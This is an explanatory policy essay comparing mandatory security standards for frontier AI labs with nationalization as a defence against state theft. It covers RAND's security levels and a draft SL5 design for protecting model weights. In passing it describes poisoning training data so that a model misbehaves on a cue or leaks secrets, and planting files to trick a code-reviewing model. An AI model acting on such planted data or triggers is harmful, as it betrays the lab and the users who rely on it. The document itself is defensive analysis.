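# Mandatory security standards for frontier AI labs as a substitute for nationalization

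## Model weights, theft and the forms of state control

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The leading American labs are private, and their models are valuable enough that foreign intelligence services may try to steal them. The state could respond by taking over the labs, which is nationalization, or by leaving them in private hands under a security mandate. A mandate would legally require labs to reach a stated level of protection, with inspections and penalties for those that fall short. The state could also vet staff for access to secrets and lend the labs its expertise in catching spies. People disagree about whether this approach would make nationalization unnecessary for preventing theft.

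On 28 February 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took questions on X about a new contract with the Pentagon, many of which touched on nationalization. He replied that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but added that this did not seem very likely on the current course (Kahn, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In June, R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argued against state control, and in October the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026).

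### What an attacker can take

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists mainly of a very long list of numbers. During training, computers run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust the numbers a little at a time until the output is good. The finished numbers, called the model weights, hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of them and suitable chips can run the model.

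Producing that list is expensive. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that examined how labs could protect their weights, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The computing power used in frontier training has been growing roughly fivefold a year, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), so current models very likely cost a good deal more. The money goes on chips, training data and research into methods, and the result is stored in one set of files.

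A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the expense of training it. According to RAND, he then needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and computing power to run it. He may be able to work out the architecture from the weights, and RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Nobody then monitors or restricts what he does with the model. The lab still has its original, may not notice the theft, and cannot get the copy back. By 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

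Stealing weights doesn't give the thief any chips, so a thief who is short of computing power can run only a limited number of copies at once. A frontier model's weights also take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorized copy easier to notice than a stolen memo. If a developer publishes its weights for anyone to download (an open-weight release), there is nothing left to steal. Most Chinese AI companies release their best models this way, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, though Alibaba held back the weights of its latest Qwen flagship, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

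Thieves may also target algorithmic insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include a better way to clean training data or a trick that makes a finished model cheaper to run. Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen insight can improve every model he trains afterwards, provided he has the chips, data and engineers to train them. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more useful. Someone who had obtained it before publication would have gained an advantage with each later model. Such advantages can be considerable. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of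 performance.

Insights are also much easier to steal than weights. The attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is compact enough that someone could learn it by overhearing a phone call. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. The hacker had no known ties to a foreign government, so the theft may not have required a state's resources. Stealing the weights does not usually give a thief the insights as well. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that weights reveal a model's architecture and little else about the lab's research. The exception is a model trained on the lab's internal documents, because the thief could ask it for the secrets.

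In distillation, a company sends a lab's model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them, all without breaking in. In September 2026 three US agencies (the National Security Agency, the cyber-defence agency CISA and the FBI) warned that China-based AI companies were doing this to American frontier models, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. Securing the weights does little to prevent distillation, because the attacker uses the model as a customer. Even a lab that guarded its files perfectly could lose ground to imitators for as long as it sold access, whether it was private or state-owned. The law on distillation is also less settled than the law on stealing weights. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* treats weights and proprietary training methods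 as comfortably within the US definition of a trade secret, and the outputs of a publicly accessible model as the harder question.

A saboteur damages a model that its owner keeps, for example by tampering with the weights, poisoning the training data so that the model misbehaves when given a certain cue, or knocking the system out of service. Security specialists class theft as a loss of confidentiality, and sabotage as a loss of integrity or availability. Both RAND studies concentrate on confidentiality, so a lab that meets their standards has shown that its model is hard to steal, but it has shown less about whether the model is hard to corrupt. Some attacks combine sabotage and theft, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list one in which poisoned training data causes a model to give away its maker's secrets.

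### Why a state is a different kind of thief

A state attacker is an intelligence service or military unit, or a group working for one, that tries to steal or sabotage a model. In the American debate, the state is usually China. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the resources available for a single operation. Those resources differ widely among the top three classes.

| Attacker | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
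|---|---|---|---|
| Crime syndicate | about 10 | several months | up to $1 million |
| Leading state service, standard operation | about 100 | a year | up to $10 million |
| Most capable states, top-priority operation | about 1,000 | several years | up to $1 billion |

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes, so SL5 means protection against the last row.

Besides more money and people, a state has legal cover at home, the ability to intercept communications, and tools and access built up over decades. Because it can reuse those tools, attacking one more target costs far less than starting from nothing. RAND listed 38 routes to a model's weights, from stolen passwords to bribed employees and armed break-ins, and its experts judged that eight of them were probably infeasible for criminals but probably feasible for states. The experts agreed less about what states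 can do than about what criminals can do, as one would expect when most of the evidence is secret. Most intrusions by the more advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, so a lab's failure to detect a state attacker is only weak evidence that none has broken in.

RAND estimates that even the most capable states run only a handful of top-priority operations, but can mount standard operations more than a hundred times a year. How much protection a lab needs depends a good deal on which kind it attracts.

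A rival state with its own AI industry also has the chips and engineers to use a stolen model, whereas a gang would have to find a buyer or demand a ransom. How much the state would gain is less clear. 80,000 Hours puts China's best models about six and a half months behind the American ones on a range of tests. If that is right, a single theft would give China a model that it would otherwise match in about half a year. That is a smaller gain than the cost of training the model suggests, unless China could repeat the theft with each new model or half a year mattered enormously. AI Frontiers is most concerned about a case where the lead could matter that much, the theft of a system that can automate research and development.

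### From voluntary agreement to state ownership

A government that wants a private lab to behave differently has a range of means. They run, roughly, from the loosest tie to full possession:

1. In a voluntary agreement the lab makes a promise, and no penalty follows if it breaks it. Six AI and chip companies signed a nonbinding commitment of this kind at the White House on 29 September 2026, which Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, dismisses as self-regulation.
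2. A binding rule puts a duty on the lab by law. Inspectors check compliance, and a lab that fails faces a fine or a ban on some activity. The owners remain the owners.
3. In a conditional contract the state buys from the lab and attaches terms. In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand that it allow use of its models for "all lawful purposes". President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Secretary of War said he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*.
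4. With a minority shareholding the state owns part of the company. Washington paid for about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel and took no board seat, a model that Trump has mentioned for AI companies, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.
5. Under state direction the shareholders keep their shares, but officials approve the managers, decide which training runs go ahead, or settle who may use a model.
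6. Under ownership with operation, the state owns the lab and runs it.

From here on, "nationalization" means only the sixth form. Government ownership of a majority of the shares would not by itself count. The US Treasury owned most of the new General Motors after the 2009 bankruptcy but largely left management to run the company.

These forms of control are ordered by how close they come to ownership, but a form closer to ownership does not always give the state more power over a lab's security. A government with a tenth of the shares and no board seat has less say over who enters the server room than an inspector who can impose a fine. The Anthropic case suggests that a large customer can also put great pressure on a lab without owning any of it.

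Some writers use "nationalization" much more broadly. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and national-security vetoes, and concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun. These are real forms of state involvement, but the broad definition is unhelpful here. If every serious security requirement is already a step in nationalization, we can't ask whether such requirements make nationalization unnecessary.

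A better name for the gradual process is soft nationalization, a term from the research group Convergence Analysis. It means that the state gains increasing control of private labs through many separate measures, without taking ownership. A government might begin with reporting duties, later require security clearances for key researchers, and later still put its own people on the board, each time in response to a new worry. In this model, an outright takeover is a last resort. The label fits the loosest forms of control poorly, since few people would call an ordinary purchase contract nationalization. It is still useful because it describes a gradual increase in state control, which can go far without a government ever deciding to take over a lab.

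A security mandate is a binding rule, the second form on the list. Cleared staff and counterintelligence support (threat warnings, investigations of suspected spies, test attacks on the lab's defences) involve the state more closely in the company but don't change who owns it or who decides what it builds. The substitution claim is that these measures and a mandate together remove the security reason for nationalization. The claim can hold even if theft remains possible, because state bodies lose secrets too. RAND counts several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. The fair comparison is with the protection the same lab would have under state ownership. If a private lab under a mandate can come close to that, anyone who still wants a takeover needs a reason other than theft.

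## The argument that only state ownership can stop theft

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the theft argument in Situational Awareness, a series of essays on the future of AI that he published in June 2024. It includes a chapter on espionage titled "Lock Down the Labs". He thought the leading labs guarded their research about as well as an ordinary tech start-up would. He predicted that they would leak the key breakthroughs behind AGI to China within 12 to 24 months.

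He thought algorithmic insights needed protection before model weights did, because the labs were already working out the methods that would lead to a model that can do AI research by itself. He guessed that those methods could be worth as much to China as ten to a hundred times more computing power. He thought a stolen GPT-4 would not have done much for China, and he most feared the theft of the later model that could do AI research. China could run many copies of it to build a better model, use that one to build the next, and so catch up even from far behind. People in the field call this loop an intelligence explosion.

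Aschenbrenner thought AI labs could probably learn to resist ordinary industrial espionage. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though an employee could reveal the whole basis of their profits in an hour's conversation. But he thought a lab could withstand an all-out effort by Chinese intelligence only with government help. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still get the weights if they were its top priority, and that reducing the odds below ten percent would take "more or less, a government project".

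Aschenbrenner's 24 months ended in June 2026, and the outcome is unclear. 80,000 Hours estimates that China lags by about half a year, which would fit large-scale theft but also good engineering, distillation and published research. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checked the forecasts in his essays and found substantial support for those about technology, but found that the political changes he expected had mostly not happened or had been reversed.

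### The Gladstone investigation

Much of the evidence about the labs' security comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), written by two brothers at Gladstone AI, which consults for the US government. They spent a year studying how a government-backed effort to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might succeed or fail. They interviewed over 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, former state hackers, lab researchers and executives, and data centre builders. In November 2024 they also toured an AI data centre with former special forces operators.

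Gladstone's central claim is that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. During an earlier inquiry, lab insiders had told Gladstone that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. The Washington Times (2024) reported at the time that Gladstone had met people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. For the 2025 study, a former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws. One could have given an outsider access to the weights of the lab's most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out unnoticed. He said that security staff and managers knew of both flaws and left them open for months. A former special forces operator described an attack on a data centre that would cost at most $30,000 and put a $2 billion facility out of action for six months or longer.

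An outsider can check very little of this. Harris and Harris name almost none of their sources. They blacked out many passages and randomized the length of the gaps, so readers can't tell how much is missing. They had a good reason, since the details would help attackers, but readers must take the boldest claims on trust. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes OpenAI as saying that the claims about its security "appear outdated". The researcher who reported the two flaws did not know whether anyone had since fixed them, and Harris and Harris accept that the labs' security had improved somewhat over the previous year.

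The claim that China is inside every lab depends mostly on the judgement of former officials, along with a few public cases. In one, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing AI secrets. According to the indictment, which Aschenbrenner quotes, he pasted source files into the Apple Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. The case is good evidence that an insider can get secrets out of even a well-defended company, but much weaker evidence that every lab has a spy. The theft argument relies on the investigation only to show that at least some labs were far from ready for a state attacker in 2024 and early 2025, and the investigation as a whole makes that likely.

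### Five premises

Neither work lays out its reasoning as a formal argument. The steps that lead from theft to nationalization are these:

1. Frontier models will decide the balance of power between states.
2. Rival states will therefore give the theft of those models top priority.
3. Private labs will not or cannot protect the models against such an effort.
4. The state can protect them.
5. The state can do so only by owning the labs or running them.

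The best support for premise 1 is the research loop that Aschenbrenner described. A lead of a few months means little while both sides improve at the same rate. But if the leader's models speed up its own research, the gap grows every month, and the first country to reach superintelligence might end up with weapons and defences that nobody else can match. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with Patel, he called superintelligence "absolutely decisive for national power".

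Without the loop, the premise looks much weaker. Frontier models "depreciate within months", according to Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), which argues for public ownership on grounds other than theft. If newer models soon overtake a stolen one, a thief has to keep stealing to keep up. Washington also hasn't acted as though the models were decisive. Dubach notes that it has allowed commercial deals and loosened export controls where Aschenbrenner expected a security crackdown. However, governments are often slow to notice when a technology is decisive.

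The theft argument requires only the weaker claim that a stolen model would harm the United States enough to justify very expensive protection. Supporters of a mandate also rely on this claim, because there would be no reason to impose military-style security on private companies if theft would do little harm.

A long record of Chinese industrial espionage supports premise 2. Aschenbrenner cites an FBI director's statement that China's hacking operation is bigger than those of all other major nations combined. Some former National Security Agency (NSA) officers told Harris and Harris that, on the present course, the most likely outcome is that a rival state steals the weights and sabotages the lab just as it nears superintelligence. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the data centres that run AI systems as "increasingly lucrative targets" for spies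 and saboteurs.

But a state can spy on a large scale without making its target a top priority. RAND estimates that top-priority operations are rare, and China has cheaper ways to get much of what it wants, such as distilling American models or hiring the people who built them. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them jobs. He also conceded that the Chinese leadership was probably not yet making its most extreme efforts, so American labs only had to stay ahead of a threat that was still growing.

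The largest operations in RAND's classification also take several years, and a model goes out of date long before that. A state that invested so much would want a lasting presence inside the lab, so that it could take each new model and insight. Premise 2 is therefore a forecast, which is plausible if models become much more valuable. Waiting to see whether it comes true would be risky, because defences against such an operation take years to build.

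### Unwilling or unable

The phrase "will not or cannot" in premise 3 covers two different problems, and they call for different remedies.

A lab that *will not* protect its models has the wrong incentives. Suppose strict security slows research by ten percent. If one lab adopts it alone, that lab falls behind its American rivals and may lose customers, investors and staff. If every lab adopts it, their order stays the same. The country then advances ten percent more slowly but keeps what it discovers, which Aschenbrenner thought far better than advancing at full speed and having everything stolen. He called this a tragedy of the commons, a situation in which each party does what suits it and all end up worse off. A binding rule is the usual remedy, because a lab that adopts strict security then no longer falls behind its American rivals. The rule would not slow Chinese labs, so American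 labs would still lose ground to them from the ten percent slowdown.

One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders did not care about security because nobody would fire them for neglecting it, whereas they would lose their power and their chance at glory if the company fell behind. He added that this was only his guess. Better evidence would come from watching how labs respond to an enforceable rule. Inspectors could record how long known flaws stay open and how many employees can reach the weights, before and after penalties take effect. If those numbers improved sharply, unwillingness was a large part of the problem. If labs spent the money and still failed the tests, the cause would be something other than unwillingness.

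A lab may be unable to protect its models, however hard it tries. A former state hacker told the brothers that AI companies have money and clever people, but that this kind of security is "just not in their skillset". Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out to Perrigo that criminal gangs had already hacked their way to the chipmaker Nvidia's intellectual property, and that China's intelligence services are far more capable. Similarly, the advocacy group ARI (2026) argues that weaknesses in the infrastructure on which AI runs extend across companies, so "no single company can defend against them alone". It proposes that government and industry share information and coordinate their defences, with the companies still privately owned.

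Some of the capability that labs lack is skill, which a rich company can hire. The rest is held by the state, such as secret knowledge of how foreign intelligence services break in and the legal authority to act against them abroad. Fining a lab won't give it either of these. Harris and Harris found that frontier labs did not even receive regular briefings on the threats they faced, so their failures up to then are weak evidence of how well they could do with full government support. Testing this would require giving a private lab that support and then having a government team attack it with the methods a foreign service would use.

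The expert whose estimate Aschenbrenner relayed thought that a purely private effort would probably fail and that something like a government project might succeed. The estimate doesn't cover the intermediate case of a private lab that must meet a strict standard and gets the state's help in doing so.

Premise 4, that the state can protect the models, gets less scrutiny than it should. Aschenbrenner admits that the government's record is imperfect, and he lists the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government among spies' successes. The former hacker who doubted the companies thought the government could protect the models, but he also said he knew of no ultra-secure project of this size that needed so much specialized equipment at short notice. The most useful evidence would be the record of state bodies facing the same attackers, ideally on projects as large and fast-moving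 as a frontier lab. Such a record can be mixed, as it was for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, which had Soviet spies inside it.

### Does the state have to own the lab?

Premise 5 is true only if some security measure would greatly reduce theft and the state could use it in a lab it owns or runs, but could neither impose it on a private lab nor provide it to one. Checking each measure against these conditions would settle the matter.

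Aschenbrenner argues that the government has an advantage because it can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison, guard the data centres, and draw on the NSA's expertise. None of these obviously requires the state to own the lab. Employees of private defence contractors already hold security clearances and can go to prison for leaking secrets. Harris and Harris add a more aggressive measure, a counterintelligence team that hunts for spies and disrupts foreign operations before they reach the lab. A company could not lawfully do much of that itself, but the state could do it for the company.

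Other candidates are harder to dismiss. A government in charge of a lab could halt a profitable product overnight to close a security hole, without arguing with shareholders or waiting for a court. It could also merge several labs into one guarded project, though whether one project is safer than several is a separate question. If premise 5 is right, it is probably because of powers like these.

Aschenbrenner himself does not insist on state ownership. In *The Project*, a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the government would be leading the effort to build AGI by 2027 or 2028. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He wrote that "this doesn't need to look like literal nationalization", although he said it might. He expected something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing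 or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government. In a footnote he described the plan as "unprecedentedly privatized" by the standards of weapons of mass destruction, since private companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one.

So his Project requires state direction but not formal ownership. Dubach and other commentators who describe it as a government takeover are right that the government would be in command, but "takeover" suggests a change of owner, which the plan doesn't require. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies, and the Project is a good example.

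Even if everything Aschenbrenner wrote about Chinese espionage is correct, his argument gives little support to the claim that the state must *own* the labs. It might still show that the state has to *run* them, and a defender of mandates has to address that too. Aschenbrenner is less clear on this point. He wrote that a private company probably could not achieve good enough security against China's full effort, and that security alone was, in some sense, enough to make a government project necessary. But he said this security would require "extensive cooperation from the US intelligence community", strict limits on staff and government protection of the data centres, and a private lab could have all of that. He found regulation too slow, but he was writing there about unsafe AI in a crisis that changes every week, and he did not compare his Project with a security mandate.

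A mandate strict enough to stop a state attacker would closely resemble the Project in some respects. The government might decide who could work on the most advanced models and in which buildings. But a company that met the standard would still choose which models to build, whom to sell them to and how to spend its profits. Supporters of a mandate and supporters of state direction mainly disagree about whether that freedom leaves an opening for spies.

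Harris and Harris do not call for state ownership either. Perrigo describes their study as neither for nor against a national project. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked, including some inside the government, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day. The brothers therefore suggest a public-private partnership in which the government supervises and watches security closely. They also want excellent security around the existing labs even if no national project starts. The plainest call for nationalization in their study comes from a researcher who took Jeremie Harris aside during a lab tour and asked him to recommend it.

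Someone who makes the substitution claim rejects premise 5 but can accept the other four. They can believe that frontier models will decide the balance of power, that China will do almost anything to get them, and that no company can stop it alone, and still think that a mandate with state support would be enough. Arnold (2025), a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, comes close to this position in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*. He regards the labs as dangerously insecure and calls it "a recipe for failure" to ask companies to defend themselves against a determined state, but he thinks that a full Manhattan Project-style programme "may not be necessary". For high-risk models, he would instead require government-audited data centres, government-vetted and cleared staff, and rules that treat the models as state secrets. He states the substitution claim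 more than he defends it, because he does not show that these measures would protect a model as well as a takeover would.

### When a mandate counts as a substitute

A mandate is a substitute for nationalization if its protection against theft is about as strong as state ownership's, starts as soon, and lasts. If a mandate fails on any of these, the theft argument still holds, at least in part.

Protection here is measured by the chance that a particular kind of attacker gets the weights or the insights within a particular time. Nobody can measure that chance exactly, but it is the right thing to estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that a nationalized lab would face a five percent risk of theft each year. A mandate that brought the risk to six percent would be an adequate substitute, since few people would take over an industry for the sake of one percentage point, but a mandate that left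 it at 30 percent would not be, even if the risk had been much higher before.

Secure data centres take a long time to build. An expert who works with the labs told Harris and Harris that even the fourth of RAND's five security levels would take at least a year and a half to reach, and that the fifth would almost certainly require new data centres. Teams that looked into upgrading an existing data centre to the necessary standard had provisionally concluded that it couldn't be done. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that security is simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and warns that the data centres now being built are not on track to resist advanced state attackers. A nationalized lab would need the same new buildings and face the same delay. Which route is faster therefore depends on whether it takes longer to pass and enforce a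 law or to carry out a takeover and get the lab working again.

Protection also has to last, because risks accumulate. A steady five percent annual risk of theft comes to about 23 percent over five years. If a mandate matched that rate for two years, but the annual risk then rose to 20 percent, perhaps because inspectors lost their funding or the labs lobbied for exemptions, the five-year risk would be about 54 percent. Security at a state-owned lab can also weaken when budgets shrink or a new administration loses interest.

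Neither a mandate nor nationalization can provide perfect security, so a mandate should be compared with a real nationalized lab. Harris and Harris call perfect security impossible, and for attacks on data centres they would accept defences good enough for the United States to identify the attacker and threaten retaliation. Immediately after a takeover, the lab would have the same buildings, the same Chinese-made components and mostly the same staff. If Harris and Harris are right that China has already penetrated it, the spies would still be there. A takeover might also damage the lab it was meant to protect. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard raises the problem of tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people have never written down. Researchers who refused to work for the government could take that knowledge with them, possibly to a foreign competitor.

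The comparison should also assume a realistic mandate, with too few qualified inspectors and companies that look for the cheapest way to pass. Comparing a perfectly enforced rule with an ordinary government agency would be just as misleading.

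## What security against a top intelligence service requires

A lab's defenders have to keep the same attackers away from the same files whether the government or a company owns it. How mandatory standards compare with nationalization depends partly on which defences are needed, how many of them exist today, and how long the rest would take to build.

### RAND's five levels

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) built RAND's five-level security scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior people from frontier labs and six government security specialists, and asked how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each of 38 routes to a model's weights. They then assigned each defence to the lowest level at which the attacker had more than a 20 percent chance of using the method it guards against.

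| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Main additions at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, encryption, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or a disloyal employee | Fewer people with access, restricted ways of using the weights, two independent layers of defence |
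| SL4 | A standard operation by a leading state service | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

Layers are independent if breaking one does not help an attacker break the next. If an attacker has an even chance of getting through each layer, he would get through two independent layers one time in four, and through eight one time in 256. Layers are hard to make fully independent in practice, because one administrator may hold the keys to several.

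A lab at SL3 is still much like an ordinary company with a well-defended network. It has reduced the number of people and programs that can access the weights, and it closely monitors those that still can. From SL4 upwards, RAND no longer lets the lab rely on software or general-purpose hardware for its most critical protections, because a state service may know of flaws that nobody else has found. At SL5 the lab cuts the weights off completely from the outside world. If an important system breaks down, it stays down until staff can repair it without connecting an outside device.

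The experts' estimates show why SL5 is so demanding. They gave a crime syndicate less than a 20 percent chance of getting a spy hired at an average tech company, and a top-priority state operation more than 80 percent. Even when a network had no outside connection, they gave the state operation a 60 to 80 percent chance of reaching it digitally. SL5 therefore requires other defences in addition to isolating the network.

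RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for the lower levels. It says a system at any of those levels can "likely" thwart its attacker, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues thought SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. They suggested the most advanced measures might take about five years to develop and install.

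These estimates are expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the 38 methods. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought RAND's SL3 measures would stop every attacker, in which case a fairly light mandate would be enough. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If they are right, a nationalized lab would lose its models too, so preventing theft could not justify a takeover. SL5 matters to the choice between a mandate and a takeover only if the truth is between these views and a very large effort would make theft much less likely.

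### A draft design for SL5

RAND did not intend its levels to serve as a formal standard. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to write one for the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft, version 0.1, published in March 2026. About 100 specialists from labs, government and data centre companies work on the technical side. The draft's acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former NSA cybersecurity director, though the people named do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

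Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker in RAND's top class, with 1,000 people, $1 billion and knowledge years ahead of published research. Their design is mainly for a lab whose models are close to doing all of its AI research. They expect such a lab to get a growing share of its earnings from internal research rather than from selling access to customers, so they design for a model used inside the lab.

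#### The isolated network and the weight enclaves

The whole SL5 network is air-gapped, so it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. This removes the easiest route for a distant attacker. The network contains smaller zones called weight enclaves, and only machines inside an enclave can read the protected models' weights. Training and running a model both happen inside the enclaves.

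The two zones let researchers work fairly freely without giving them direct access to the weights. A researcher who wants to try a new training method writes the code in the outer network, where she can experiment. Before the code can enter the enclave, it must pass testing and receive a digital signature, which shows that the lab has approved it and that nobody has altered it since. The enclave runs the code and sends back the results. Nobody may write code interactively inside the enclave, because that would let a person run untested instructions next to the weights. Experiments that a model designs itself run on confined machines in the outer network.

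Each enclave must fit inside one facility. The outer network may cover several sites, but traffic between them must be encrypted twice, by devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one company's product does not expose the traffic. Enclaves at different sites may not connect directly. Staff who need to move weights between enclaves must carry them on encrypted disks.

#### Shielded buildings

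Computers give off faint radio signals and draw slightly different amounts of power as they work, and a skilled listener can recover information from both. The draft therefore borrows the American government's construction rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure that blocks sound and radio signals, and equipment smooths the power supply. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden, as are windows unless safety rules require them.

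The draft also calls for shielding on the computer racks inside the enclaves. This shielding must provide 100 decibels of reduction across a wide range of frequencies, which means that at most one ten-billionth of a signal's power gets out. The draft leaves open whether the racks need that much, given that the building is already shielded.

Entrances have two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an employee. Two authorized people must always be present, which makes it harder for a single spy to act. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is in the open, and within 15 if it is locked away.

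#### Chips that do not trust the computer around them

AI models run on specialized chips called accelerators. In an ordinary server, a host computer controls the accelerator and may be able to read its memory, so an attacker who takes over the host may get the model's weights too. The draft requires accelerators that can block the host from reading their memory. The chip receives encrypted data, decrypts it internally, does the calculation and encrypts the result before releasing it. Traffic between chips is also encrypted, so an attacker who taps a cable gets nothing useful.

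The accelerator must reject any code without a valid signature and be able to prove to other machines which software it is running. It also needs protection against physical tampering, because data has to be readable inside the chip during calculation.

Current products fall short of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends partly on the host's main processor, and commercial suppliers do not promise protection against physical attacks on the chip. These features have to go into the design before manufacturing starts, so a lab that wants them in 2029 has to persuade chipmakers years earlier.

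#### Checks on suppliers and data

A spy who tampers with a chip at the factory could get around every other protection. The draft therefore requires labs to keep an inventory of their suppliers, apply the same rules to subcontractors, buy from more than one source where they can, and inspect important parts, for instance with X-rays. They must also test the security features of a sample of accelerators.

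Thiergart and colleagues treat outside data as another supply an attacker can contaminate. An attacker might poison the training data or plant a malicious file to trick a model that checks the lab's code. All outside data therefore waits in a separate staging area until automatic screening clears it, and people review what the screening flags.

### The limit on outgoing data

If a thief gets past the defences described so far and reaches the weights, a cap on outgoing data can still slow the theft. Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how much data can leave in a given time, and the limit holds even if the thief controls the enclave's software.

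The draft does not set a figure, so these numbers are illustrative. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. If at most 5 gigabytes can leave the enclave each day, a thief who uses the entire limit needs 1,000 ÷ 5 = 200 days to take a full copy. If the lab's own results use 4 of the 5 gigabytes, the thief can take 1 gigabyte a day and needs 1,000 days, or nearly three years.

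If copying the model takes two hundred days, the lab's monitors have that long to detect the thief, and the model is going out of date meanwhile. Two hundred days is about six and a half months, which is also 80,000 Hours' estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones. If that estimate is right, China would have built an equally good model by the time the copy was complete. The delay helps less if the gap is wider, or if a stolen model would still be valuable when it was a generation old.

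A thief who could store the model at half a byte per weight would need 100 days rather than 200 to copy it out, so a lab has to base its cap on outgoing data on the size of the smallest version worth stealing. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method also fails if a lab needs to send out results nearly as large as the model, and say that such a lab would need other controls.

The cap does little to protect algorithmic insights. At five gigabytes a day, or about 58 kilobytes a second, a two-page description of a new training method (about 5 kilobytes) could leave in a tenth of a second. The cap also doesn't prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers, or stop someone from carrying out a disk or damaging a model with poisoned incoming data. Other parts of the design have to address these threats.

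Some of the experts whom Nevo and colleagues interviewed thought output limits were extremely useful and would barely disturb legitimate work. Others thought the limits were ineffective and very harmful to that work. They may disagree partly because they had different uses of the model in mind. At roughly six bytes a word, 5 gigabytes holds more than 800 million words, which is ample for a research staff. But a public chatbot that sent 1,000 words a day to each of 100 million users would need about 600 gigabytes a day, and a cap that allowed this would let an attacker copy out the whole 1,000-gigabyte model in less than two days. A cap can therefore give much more protection to a model that serves researchers than to one that serves the public.

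### What the draft leaves open

One of three large uncertainties that Thiergart and colleagues name is whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a top intelligence service, even with several encryption devices in a row. If nobody can, labs will have to move large amounts of data between sites by disk, and training one model across several data centres may become impractical. They suggest exchanging updates between sites once a day on disks, but call the idea speculative.

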